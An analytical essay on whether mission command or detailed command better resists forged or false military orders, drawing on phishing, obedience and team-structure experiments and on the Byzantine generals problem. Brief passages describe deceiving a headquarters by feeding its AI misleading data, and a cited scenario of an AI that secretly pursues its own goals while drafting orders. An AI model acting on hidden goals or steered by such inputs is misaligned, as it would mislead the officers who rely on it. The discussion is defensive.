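The main weakness of detailed command is that each unit knows only its own task. One platoon blocks a road, another guards a telephone exchange, and a third escorts a general home. None of these tasks is alarming by itself, and the lieutenant at the broadcasting building could carry out every line of her order without learning its purpose. Asking about a time or a map reference is normal under detailed command, but a lieutenant who asks why her platoon is guarding a door may seem slow or insubordinate.

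Someone still has to make the pieces fit together, though. If forty platoons are to move on a common schedule, planners at headquarters must check that no two columns need the same road at the same time. A plotter using detailed command therefore has to recruit or deceive the planners. An army could watch a planning staff of ten much more easily than it could watch several hundred lieutenants.

That protection depends on people doing the planning. If software can reconcile forty schedules by itself, each staff officer might approve one section of the order, and nobody would need to read all of it. Mission command would be less exposed to this because it doesn't need most of those schedules, but an attacker could use the same software to write a convincing statement of the commander's intent.

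### Deceiving a headquarters through its AI

In *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* (Modern War Institute, 2025), U.S. Army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas discuss how to deceive an enemy who relies on AI. They think drones and satellites have made armies very hard to hide, so planners should try to control how the enemy interprets what he sees.

The deceptions at Cannae in 216 BCE and before the Normandy landings in 1944 both worked because they agreed with what the enemy already believed. At Cannae, the Romans could see almost all of Hannibal's army. He put his weaker troops in the centre, the Romans attacked them as he expected, and his African infantry and cavalry closed in from the sides. Before Normandy, the Allies couldn't conceal the forces they were gathering in southern England. The Germans thought Calais was the most likely landing place, so the Allies encouraged that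 belief with fake headquarters, radio traffic, double agents and an imaginary army under General George Patton. After the landings, German commanders kept their reserves near Calais, waiting for an attack that never came.

Askew and Salinas want future planners to deceive both commanders and the algorithms that advise them. One method is to feed an AI system data that is accurate but misleading. Another is to flood it with false signals, or show it inputs unlike its training data, until the staff no longer trust it.

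The essay's argument can easily be extended to compare centralized armies with decentralized ones, though the essay doesn't do so itself. When an army sends all its reports to one headquarters and makes its decisions there, an attacker has a single target, and every order that follows a successful deception will repeat the error. If decisions are spread among many officers who can each see different ground, the attacker has to mislead many of them. All else being equal, a centralized army should be easier to deceive through its AI.

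All else may not be equal if officers depend on the same AI. Another article from the U.S. Army War College, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describes an officer named Shevchenko whose AI flags some heat signatures as a possible artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without looking at the full sensor feeds, and the article presents this as modern mission command. Authority is decentralized, but one corrupted AI could mislead every officer who relies on it as surely as a corrupted headquarters could.

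A centralized army can also train against the danger. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that leaders in China's army, which outsiders usually regard as highly centralized, drill their teams to spot when their own machines are wrong. The number of separate sources behind decisions may therefore matter more than the number of people making them.

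### How often a suspicion is right

Some invented numbers help to show what would settle these arguments. Nobody has measured the rates that follow, and they are only an illustration.

Suppose five out of 50,000 orders are false, and officers under detailed command become suspicious of 20% of false orders and 1% of genuine ones. Officers under mission command know more about the purpose, but they also see more departures from the plan, so suppose they become suspicious of 60% of false orders and 3% of genuine ones.

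| In 50,000 orders | Detailed command | Mission command |
|---|---|---|
| False orders that arouse suspicion | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 1,500 |
| Suspicions that are right | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 500 |

For mission command, the chance that a suspicious order really is false is:

(0.0001 × 0.60) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.60 + 0.9999 × 0.03) ≈ 0.002

Detailed command gives the same result because, with the numbers chosen here, an officer under either philosophy is twenty times as likely to suspect a false order as a genuine one. If officers under mission command doubted 6% of genuine orders instead, only about one suspicion in 1,000 would be right.

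People tend to find such results surprising. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick ones. He applies the same reasoning to a small computer network that logs a million entries a day, about twenty of them from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than about one harmless entry in 100,000.

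An officer who refused every order she doubted would turn down about 500 genuine orders for each false one, and no army could function that way. Refusing them all would be worthwhile only if obeying a false order did more than 500 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one.

If querying an order takes five minutes and always settles whether it is genuine, catching one false order takes about 42 hours of officers' time, spread over some 500 conversations. That is a small amount of time to spend on stopping a coup or saving a brigade. Querying is less worthwhile if a five-minute delay could lead to deaths, or if the person queried also believes the false order. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the same dilemma in computing, rejects both acting on every alarm, which is too costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. It proposes a similar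 middle course, "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms.

People also lose trust in alarms that are often false. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In the example above, almost all the alarms are false. An officer who queries many orders and is always told they are genuine will probably stop asking. Since officers under mission command raise three times as many false alarms in this example, their advantage might not last. An attacker could make them stop asking sooner by first sending harmless but peculiar orders, much as burglars set off alarms during working hours so that the guards get used to them.

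The figure of one in 10,000 is an average, so officers can trust their suspicions more on some days than on others. If a warning goes out that false orders are circulating, and one order in 100 is now false, about one suspicion in six will be right. An officer who reports even one forged order therefore makes other officers' doubts much more useful.

### Ten officers and one source

A large operation involves many people, and only one of them has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose ten officers each handle part of a false order. This order is harder to detect than the ones above because its purpose is concealed and each officer sees only a fragment. Suppose also that each officer has a 5% chance of noticing under detailed command and a 20% chance under mission command. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, under detailed command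 and 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or 89%, under mission command.

| Chance that the false order meets at least one effective challenge | Detailed command (5% each) | Mission command (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten officers notice independently and all who notice query by an independent path | 40% | 89% |
| All ten rely on one source | 5% | 20% |
| Ten notice independently, but only a quarter of those who notice query by an independent path | 12% | 40% |

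If all ten officers rely on one source, such as the same AI summary, they will either all be fooled or all notice, so they are no more likely to catch a false order than one officer alone. Ten officers under mission command with a shared source are therefore less likely to catch it than five under detailed command with separate sources, who together have a 23% chance.

The last row covers the case where officers under mission command learn to act without checking. If only a quarter of those who notice a problem query it by an independent path, their 89% falls to 40%, the same figure that detailed command reaches if everyone who notices a problem asks. Which philosophy is easier to exploit would then depend on how many officers ask when something seems wrong, and we can't get that number from doctrine or economic theory.

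Adding officers also makes it more likely that someone will doubt a genuine order. If each of ten officers independently doubts 1% of genuine orders, about 10% of those orders will be doubted by at least one of them. If each doubts 3%, the share rises to 26%.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding guards can make a facility less secure. One error may disable all of them at once (a common-mode error), each may leave the work to the others, or managers may take more risks because they feel safe. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Officers could fail in the same ways. For example, a captain who knows that nine colleagues have received the same order may assume that one of them has already checked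 it.

Asking the AI that drafted an order whether the order is sound would also mean relying on one source. Defense One (2026) describes a study whose participants followed an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". It also cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth. An officer who took her doubts to the same system that had misled her commander might be reassured by its answer.

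### The Byzantine generals

Even if several officers notice a problem, they still have to agree on what to do when some of the messages they receive may be lies. Computer scientists know this as the Byzantine generals problem, after Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who wanted computers to keep working when a faulty component sends different information to different parts of the system. They imagined a commanding general who sends an order to attack or retreat to several lieutenants. Any of these people, including the commander, may be a traitor who says whatever he likes to each of the others. The task is to find a procedure that satisfies two conditions:

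1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

If messages are unsigned, no procedure works for a group of three, a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander gave them different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if Lieutenant 2 really was told to retreat, he has to retreat for the same reason. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

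A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and tells each lieutenant something different, all three have the same set of reports and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal when messages are unsigned, so it takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals to cope with *m* traitors.

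Even this assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that he can tell when one is missing. A cloned voice on the radio would break the second assumption. If signatures can't be forged, the problem becomes much easier and has a solution for any number of traitors. If a traitorous commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is a traitor. This supports the use of codes and signatures by armies to guard against forged orders.

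The connections between the generals also matter. If two loyal lieutenants can communicate only through traitors, no procedure can guarantee that they will obey the same order. In pure detailed command, companies talk to each other only through headquarters, so a compromised headquarters could give each of them different information. Mission command encourages direct contact between neighbouring units, which could keep the loyal ones connected. An army could add such links under detailed command too, but it would have to let its officers use them without asking headquarters first.

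The procedures also need a default for a lieutenant who receives no valid order. Lamport and colleagues chose "retreat". In a coup, the natural default would be to stay in barracks, which is what the plotters want most of the army to do, so they might gain as much from confusing loyal units as from deceiving them.

Agreement also does not mean that the order is right. If a traitorous commander sends the same false order to everyone, all the loyal lieutenants obey it, which satisfies both conditions. The same happens if a loyal commander's staff have given him a false aim. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes an AI that secretly pursues its own goals as a new kind of insider threat for armed forces (CNAS, 2026). If such a system drafted a brigade's orders, officers who compared their copies would find no differences.

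Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their discussion of real computers. A faulty input device may supply a meaningless value, and their procedure only ensures that every processor uses the same value. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system, and a procedure for combining the readings. For the captain at the bridge, the equivalent of a second radar would be the neighbouring unit that can see the quarry.

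## Experiments on obeying false or harmful orders

Whether mission command or detailed command is easier to exploit depends partly on how many people question an order that seems wrong. Researchers have measured something similar in cadets, students, nurses and soldiers, but none compared the two philosophies. In most of their experiments, the harm was obvious and the person giving the order was who he appeared to be, so participants had to decide whether to refuse but did not have to detect a deception. A few studies used a false sender or caller, and these are the closest to a test with forged orders.

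### A colonel on the seventh floor

In the spring of 2004, 512 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point received an email from a fictitious Colonel Robert Melville. He wrote that there was a problem with their grade report and that they should click on a link to make sure it was correct. Aaron Ferguson, who designed the exercise, explains in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* that the cadets could have discovered the deception by checking the academy's address book, which didn't list the colonel. They could also have noticed that he gave his office as the seventh floor of Washington Hall, a building they visited fairly often, which has no seventh floor.

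Ferguson picked four cadets at random from each year group in every company, about 12% of the academy. Of these, 80% clicked on the link. Among the freshmen, 90% did, even though their course included four hours of lessons on information security.

He had built the message around what he described as a habit among the cadets of acting on any email from a colonel, whatever it asked for and whatever the reason. One cadet who clicked admitted to having had doubts about the message, but had decided that anything sent by an Army colonel had to be genuine, even though the sender's rank was part of the forgery.

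Worry about grades could also explain the cadets' response. The message arrived three weeks before the end of the semester, and another cadet said that any email containing the word "grade" got immediate attention. Nobody received the same text from a clerk or a fellow student, so the exercise can't separate respect for rank from worry about grades.

Three days before the forged message, the commandant, whose job resembles that of a civilian dean of students, had by coincidence sent the seniors a genuine email asking them to come to his office, check their grade reports and sign them. Ferguson's team didn't know about this email. The forged message must have looked to seniors like the next step in a real procedure. Ferguson thinks this made little difference, because the sophomores and juniors, who hadn't heard from the commandant, clicked about as often as the seniors. That seems right for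 the overall figure, but an attacker with access to a headquarters could deliberately time a forged order to follow a real one.

Clicking a link is also a small act, and some cadets may have done it to find out what the message was about rather than to obey it. A captain ordered to abandon a bridge has much more to lose by complying, and she has an obvious person to call. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many officers would obey a forged order in the field.

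West Point later repeated the exercise with almost every cadet. Dodge and Ferguson, in *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness* (2006), report that 4,118 cadets received a message in September 2004, before that year's security training, and 4,136 in November 2005, within two weeks after it. Each message contained a link, an attachment, a request for the cadet's social security number, or a program to download. Technical faults spoiled the results for the downloads both times. The recent training seemed to make very little difference, though Dodge and Ferguson wanted more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

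The failure rate was highest in the first exercise, which they attributed to its small sample. This explanation is hard to accept because a random sample of 512 should normally be within four percentage points of the true figure. It seems more likely that a message about grades works best at the end of a semester, or that the cadets had heard about the colonel by September.

Cadets who did both later exercises got better at avoiding links and attachments, but they kept disclosing personal information. They seem to have learned to recognize certain kinds of message without getting into the habit of asking who wanted the information.

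Most of the cadets who failed told the researchers afterwards that they had found the messages odd but had responded anyway. Some of them may have been saving face. If they were telling the truth, though, their mistake was not querying the messages. An army with that problem would gain more by making it normal to call a colonel and ask than by teaching its officers to spot more oddities.

### A message from a friend

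A year after the first West Point exercise, researchers at Indiana University tested how much the apparent sender of an email matters. *Social Phishing* reports that they identified students' friends from public social network sites, then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that seemed to come from one of those friends. The email linked to a website with a non-university address that asked for their university password. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. Of the students who got the message from an apparent friend, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of the control group.

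The gap between West Point's 80% and the 16% does not show that a colonel's rank makes a stranger five times as persuasive. Typing in a password is a bigger step than clicking on a link, the two groups of students lived under very different rules, and only the cadets thought their grades were at stake. The comparison within Indiana is much more reliable, since the two messages were meant to differ only in their sender.

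This should worry a force that works by mission command, because a forger who can imitate a trusted commander gains the trust placed in that commander. But a familiar person is also easy to contact. Some of the Indiana students contacted the friends whose names the researchers had used, and those friends at first thought their computers had a virus. Contacting the friend exposed the forgery because it used a path independent of the forged message.

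A programming error produced a third experiment. The researchers had meant to send 260 students a message that a friend had forwarded. Instead, each student got a message that was addressed to someone else and appeared to be written by the student. Although the message made no sense, 139 students (53%) entered their passwords. The many entries in a detailed order may therefore protect a subordinate less than they seem to, since people can overlook even a glaring error in form when the rest of the message looks familiar.

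People who have just obeyed a false order are often the first who could warn others, but embarrassment may keep them quiet. After the experiment, the researchers told the students about it and opened a blog for comments, which drew 440 posts in three days. No one who posted admitted to having fallen for the message, and many insisted that they never would. Warnings also need to come quickly, since 70% of the successful deceptions took place in the first twelve hours.

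West Point's chief information officer seems to have foreseen part of this problem. Ferguson planned to send a scolding reply to every cadet who clicked, but the information officer objected that this would damage the cadets' trust in his office. Officers would probably report fewer false orders if their army punished them for being fooled.

### The doctor on the telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known experiment with a false caller. Charles Hofling and colleagues arranged for a man calling himself Dr Smith to telephone 22 hospital nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and then told her to give a patient 20 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived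 in about ten minutes.

The nurses had four reasons to refuse. They didn't know the caller, hospital rules forbade medication on a telephoned order, the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, and the dose was twice the maximum. But 21 of the 22 set out to give it. A hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient, and the pills were harmless.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Only one nurse had asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. So the 21 nurses made at least two different mistakes, since some didn't compare the order with the label and others did but trusted the caller instead.

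The nurses also said that a telephoned order hadn't alarmed them because doctors often broke the rules by giving orders by telephone, and became annoyed with nurses who refused. If an army lets urgent messages skip levels and arrive in any form, its officers may likewise stop reacting to irregular messages.

Dr Smith's order resembled detailed command, since he prescribed the drug, the dose and the time and gave no reason. Hofling's team did not test a second group of nurses whom he told what he wanted to achieve for the patient, and those nurses may have obeyed just as readily.

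Hofling also asked 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital what they would do if they received such a call, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people, mostly students, with nothing at stake, so comparing them with the 21 who obeyed doesn't show exactly how much people overrate themselves. The difference is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask soldiers how they would respond to a bad order.

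Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work. Only two nurses got ready to give the drug. Some of the changes Rank and Jacobson made to the experiment resemble what mission command offers a subordinate.

| | Hofling (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) | Resemblance to mission command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | The name of a real doctor they knew | Subordinates know their commander, though trusting him could also discourage questions |
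| Drug | An invented one, with only a label to go by | Valium, which they knew well | Subordinates understand the task well enough to judge an order |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Free to consult | Units talk to their neighbours directly |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 | |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Given the small samples, the share of nurses who would comply could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to almost 100% under Hofling's conditions, and from 1% to 35% under Rank and Jacobson's.

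Rank and Jacobson made all three changes at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The nurses may have refused because they knew how much Valium is dangerous, or because a colleague was there to say that the dose was too high. Testing every combination of the changes would take eight groups, with only about two of the 18 nurses in each. The eleven years between the experiments may also have changed how nurses dealt with doctors.

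The three changes are not all unique to mission command. A platoon that performs the same few tasks every week under detailed command would know them as well as the nurses knew Valium, and might spot a wrong quantity faster than a platoon with more freedom. Of the three changes, detailed command would most discourage consulting colleagues.

Even so, having colleagues in the room does not always prevent people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology also describes a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which 48 teams treated a child in an emergency and a senior doctor, played by an actor, ordered the wrong drug treatment. Half the teams followed the order. Their members tended to challenge each other poorly, and teams were more likely to obey when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

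That last result is the most relevant to command style in the hospital research. It is only an association, though, and the actor might have been more domineering because the team was timid. The simulation also differs from the telephone studies because the senior doctor belonged there, so checking his identity would not have helped.

In another simulation, by Violato and colleagues (2022), 59 respiratory therapy and paramedicine students faced an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube. Thirty-eight challenged him directly. Students with a heavier mental load challenged him more often, which surprised the researchers and is weak evidence against the idea that busy subordinates are always more compliant.

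In a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, nurses who had defied a doctor's inappropriate order felt more personally responsible than those who had complied, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos. This feeling may have led them to refuse, or it may have come from refusing.

### Does obeying orders make people feel less responsible?

Soldiers have less reason to question an order if they feel it makes someone else responsible for the outcome. In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling that one controls one's actions and their consequences. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared this feeling in Belgian soldiers and civilians.

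Asking people directly about their sense of agency doesn't work well, because they like to think of themselves as effective and to see themselves in a good light. The researchers therefore measured it through an illusion about time. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the gap. People usually judge the gap to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when something else moves their finger, such as magnetic stimulation of the brain, so the researchers took a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

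In the first of two studies, 40 first-year officer cadets and 40 civilian students, all men, worked in pairs. One man could give the other a real, painful electric shock in return for money, and they swapped roles halfway through. In some rounds he chose freely whether to give the shock, and in others an experimenter told him what to do. The civilians judged the gap shorter when they had chosen freely, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The cadets' estimates were much the same either way. Half the participants took their orders from an army captain in uniform and half from a civilian scientist, which made no difference to the results.

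The second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. The senior cadets' estimates resembled those of the civilians, while the estimates of the first-year cadets and the privates again hardly changed between choosing and obeying. Caspar and colleagues conclude that working at the bottom of a hierarchy can reduce people's sense of agency even when they are free to choose, and that training officers to answer for their actions may restore it.

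The time estimates only weakly support this interpretation, which would be encouraging for mission command because mission command gives junior people more responsibility. People use the scale differently, so the researchers subtracted each participant's own average from his estimates before comparing groups. A participant whose estimates are the same in both conditions therefore scores close to zero in both, whether his sense of agency is high or low. It is fairly safe to say that orders made little difference to the estimates of the first-year cadets and the privates, but much less clear that their sense of agency was low.

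When participants chose freely, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the first-year cadets. Under orders, the three groups didn't differ. The researchers tested the first-year cadets at the start of their training, so long experience of obedience can't explain much of any effect in them. Because the studies compared different people at one moment, they can't show that officer training changed anyone. Caspar and colleagues did check whether cadets with a strong sense of agency were more likely to stay in the army, but found that those who left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

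The researchers also used a measure that avoids the problem with averages. They recorded how strongly each participant's brain responded to the tone, which they take as a sign of how closely it processed the outcome. Under orders, the response was stronger in the senior cadets than in either of the other groups. Perhaps the senior cadets still paid attention to the effects of their actions when someone else had made the decision. But they also had far more schooling than the privates, and schooling alone can strengthen this response.

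The sense of agency, whatever its measure captures, may fall throughout the chain of command. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they acted on orders, and so did commanders when they gave orders for someone else to carry out. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of volunteers gave a stranger what they thought were dangerous shocks. In a variant where another person administered the shocks and the volunteer only assisted, the figure was 92.5%.

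Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, start from earlier findings that dividing a task along a hierarchy spreads responsibility among the people in it. In such a hierarchy, a staff officer would only draft an order with a concealed purpose, the commander would only sign it and the lieutenant would only carry it out, so each could feel that checking it is someone else's job.

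### Cadets who refused

In the 2020 studies almost nobody refused an order, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people with a stronger sense of agency refuse more often. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, recorded many more refusals. They scanned the brains of 53 third- and fourth-year officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy while showing them live video of a stranger's hand. In each of two sessions, a voice told the cadets 80 times to give the stranger a shock and 40 times not to, and they earned five cents for every shock they gave. The stranger was working with the researchers, and the shocks made the hand twitch but were weaker than the cadets believed.

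For comparison, they used 56 civilians from an earlier experiment with the same procedure, which Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar reported in *When the brain says "No!"* (2024).

| | Officer cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at least 10% of orders to give a shock (session with time estimates) | 62% | 75% |
| Refused at least 10% of orders to give a shock (session with pain ratings) | 66% | 71% |
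| Refused more than 90% of them across both sessions | 6 of 53 | 14 of 56 |
| Repeatedly gave shocks after an order not to | 0 | 5 |

The cadets refused fewer harmful orders than the civilians did. A few civilians also disobeyed by giving extra shocks for the money, but none of the cadets did. The difference in refusals was modest and only just statistically significant. Every cadet refused at least once, so they were not blindly obedient.

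Two features of the experiment make even this difference hard to interpret. Civilians kept the money they earned, but cadets may not earn extra income during working hours, so theirs went to a charity of their choice. Each refusal to give a shock therefore cost the charity five cents, which may have made it harder for cadets to refuse. The cadets also wore civilian clothes and took their orders from a civilian researcher. They might obey their own captain more readily, or they might judge his orders more carefully because they know what he is allowed to ask for.

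In trial runs nobody disobeyed, and participants later explained that they hadn't dared to in a hospital. The researchers therefore told everyone in advance that they didn't have to follow the instructions and that the decision was theirs. Most participants then refused at least occasionally, apparently because of this single statement from the person in charge. A commander could easily make a similar statement about querying orders, under either mission command or detailed command.

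Cadets whose time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency refused more often. But their estimates also suggested a weaker sense of agency when they refused than when they obeyed. The 2024 study found no significant link between the civilians' estimates and refusal.

Asking cadets directly whether they had felt responsible gave a better indication of who refused. In both sessions, those who said they had felt responsible refused somewhat more often, with a correlation of about 0.3. That correlation is too weak to predict what any one person would do, and the cadets answered after the experiment, when they already knew how they had behaved.

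### When the order comes with a reason

Knowing the task, having someone to consult and feeling responsible were each associated with less compliance in at least one of these studies. Mission command should encourage all three, but detailed command could too. However, an army that uses detailed command would not routinely give its soldiers the reason for an order. Of these experiments, only *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) varied whether people were given a reason, and those who were given one refused less.

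Caspar recruited 180 volunteers in pairs, who took turns giving and receiving real, mildly painful shocks. Over headphones, she ordered each of them 64 times to shock the other. Half the volunteers heard a reason for the orders, and the rest learned only that she would explain everything at the end. Volunteers who heard a reason refused 20.4% of the orders to give a shock, compared with 43.3% for those who didn't. A payment of five cents per shock lowered refusals by about as much, from 45.4% to 25.1%.

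The reason was also untrue. Caspar told the volunteers that she was running a control study of how pressing buttons related to brain activity, when she was actually studying disobedience. She even attached electrodes to their fingers and connected the electrodes to a real machine. An authority gave a plausible but false purpose for a harmful order, and refusals fell by half. An attacker who sends the captain at the bridge a new reason along with her new task would hope for the same result.

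Some groups of volunteers also had rounds in which they could choose whether to give a shock, and a few of these volunteers said this freedom had made them more willing to follow orders in the other rounds. Among volunteers who had both a reason and payment, 8 of 30 with free rounds deliberately disobeyed, compared with 13 of 30 without them. Among those who had no reason, the free rounds made no visible difference (23 of 30 with them and 24 of 30 without). These numbers are too small to rely on, though Caspar's supplementary analysis also found less disobedience where there were free rounds. If the effect is real, officers who usually have a lot of freedom might be more willing to obey the occasional order that leaves them none.

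The more often the first partner refused to give shocks, the more often the second tended to refuse after they swapped roles, with a correlation of 0.51. Some may have been returning the treatment they had received. But if refusals do spread, an officer who openly refuses a false order does more good than one who quietly ignores it.

These experiments used orders to hurt someone, which the volunteers could recognize as harmful without help. They could use the reason they were given only to decide whether it justified the shocks. Under mission command, the captain uses the reason to plan, and she can check it against the trucks still queuing in the town. Caspar's volunteers could check theirs only against the electrodes on their fingers, which Caspar had attached to make the reason more believable.

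## Experiments comparing rigid and flexible command teams

Most people in the obedience experiments faced a strange order mostly alone, but when an order's purpose is concealed, no single person may have enough information to object. The lieutenant at the broadcasting building has a list of people to admit, another platoon has a roadblock near parliament, and a clerk has noticed that nobody booked any umpires. They could recognize the plot only by combining what they know. Researchers have compared how rigid and flexible teams do this kind of work.

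### A plot in 68 pieces

Most of this research uses ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust), a networked computer game made for a U.S. Department of Defense research programme. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts and try to work out who is planning a fictitious terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen.

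Nissen and Leweling (2010) explain the rules in *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations*. Each player receives two short clues at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten, for a total of 68 across the team. No player can solve the puzzle alone, and the team can't solve it until the last clues arrive. Players may send a clue to a colleague, post it on a shared screen, or read what others have posted, but they may not talk. Each player submits their own answer.

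In the hierarchy, one leader directs four team leaders, who have three analysts each. Each team works on one question, such as who or what, and its members see only their own team's screen. The alternative, an "edge organization", has no leaders or teams. Anyone may send a clue to anyone and read all four screens. *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) describes the idea as moving knowledge and power to the edges of an organization.

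An edge organization resembles mission command because its members communicate directly with their peers and choose their own methods. In the hierarchy, each team knows little beyond its own task, as in detailed command.

### Teams of people

Nissen and Leweling recruited 68 people with military or government experience, divided them into four teams and had each team play four games. The researchers scored speed and accuracy from 0 to 1, with higher scores for faster and more accurate answers. Edge organizations were faster than hierarchies, scoring 0.47 against 0.33. Their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.69 against 0.66, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

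In some games, players could also exchange "postcards" with their best guesses about the plot. The edge organizations' speed advantage came entirely from those games.

| | Edge: speed | Hierarchy: speed | Edge: accuracy | Hierarchy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues only | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Clues and postcards | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Players who exchanged postcards were more accurate under both structures, though the hierarchies became much slower. In an army, the equivalent of a postcard would be a lieutenant telling a colleague "I think someone is using us to stage a coup", which is more useful than telling him that she has a list of names. The evidence is thin because the first row of the table compares just two teams, one that played all the edge games without postcards and another that played all the hierarchy games without them.

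Leweling and Nissen report that teams that changed from a hierarchy to an edge organization did as well as before or better. Those that changed from an edge organization to a hierarchy did worse at first and then recovered. A military unit might likewise be worse at piecing information together just after its commander takes closer control. But only one team made each change in the 2010 experiment.

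A larger set of 26 games, half of them with hierarchies, gave a clearer result. Manso (2012), in *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT*, reports that the edge organizations were faster, shared more information and gave more correct answers than the hierarchies.

The two kinds of team may not have worked differently. In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen used ELICIT data from seven sites in five countries to examine who communicated with whom. Both kinds of team communicated in a star-like pattern, with information flowing towards a centre. At five of the seven sites, the edge organizations were more star-like than the hierarchies. Stanton and colleagues attribute this to the task, because the quickest way to solve a puzzle with one fixed answer is to collect the clues in one place.

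Officers who are free to talk to their neighbours may likewise send everything to headquarters because it is convenient. That would help against a plot by outsiders, but if the false aim had entered at headquarters, the evidence would go to the people who had already been deceived.

### Teams of software agents

Manso ran 135 games with simple software agents instead of people, because people are expensive and unpredictable. He compared five structures, testing each with 27 combinations of slow, average and fast agents. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows it adjusted for the agents' effort.

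| Structure | Effectiveness | Effectiveness for effort spent |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams with no contact | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Team leaders linked by a go-between | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Central coordinator who sees all four screens | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Teams with leaders, but everyone connected | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Edge organization | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The structure with a central coordinator did almost as well as the fully connected teams, with much less effort. Part of the increase from 0.30 to 0.97 comes from the scoring, because this structure succeeded if the coordinator alone found the answer, while the results for the first two structures depended on the answers of all four team leaders.

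The coordinator received all 68 clues, but no team leader received more than 20. This arrangement can uncover somebody else's plot with little sharing of information, but it is dangerous if the coordinator is part of the plot or relies on corrupted software, because nobody else has enough clues to notice. In an edge organization, all 17 agents ended up with every clue.

Human coordinators were also less dependable than simulated ones. In Manso's earlier games with people, teams with a central coordinator were less effective than those with a go-between, and one coordinator never submitted an answer. In the simulation, edge organizations usually fell short of a perfect score when most of their agents were slow, whereas a centralized team mainly needed one good coordinator.

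Alberts and Vassiliou (2015), in *The Quest for Key Information*, varied where the clues arrived. They combined four structures, four sets of rules for sharing information and four tasks. In the easiest task, every essential clue went straight to the team that needed it, while in the hardest, more than half of the clues went elsewhere. The ordinary hierarchy succeeded only at the easiest task, and a better-connected hierarchy failed only at the hardest. Changing the sharing rules, for example by telling agents to pass clues on before evaluating them, never enabled the ordinary hierarchy to succeed at the harder tasks.

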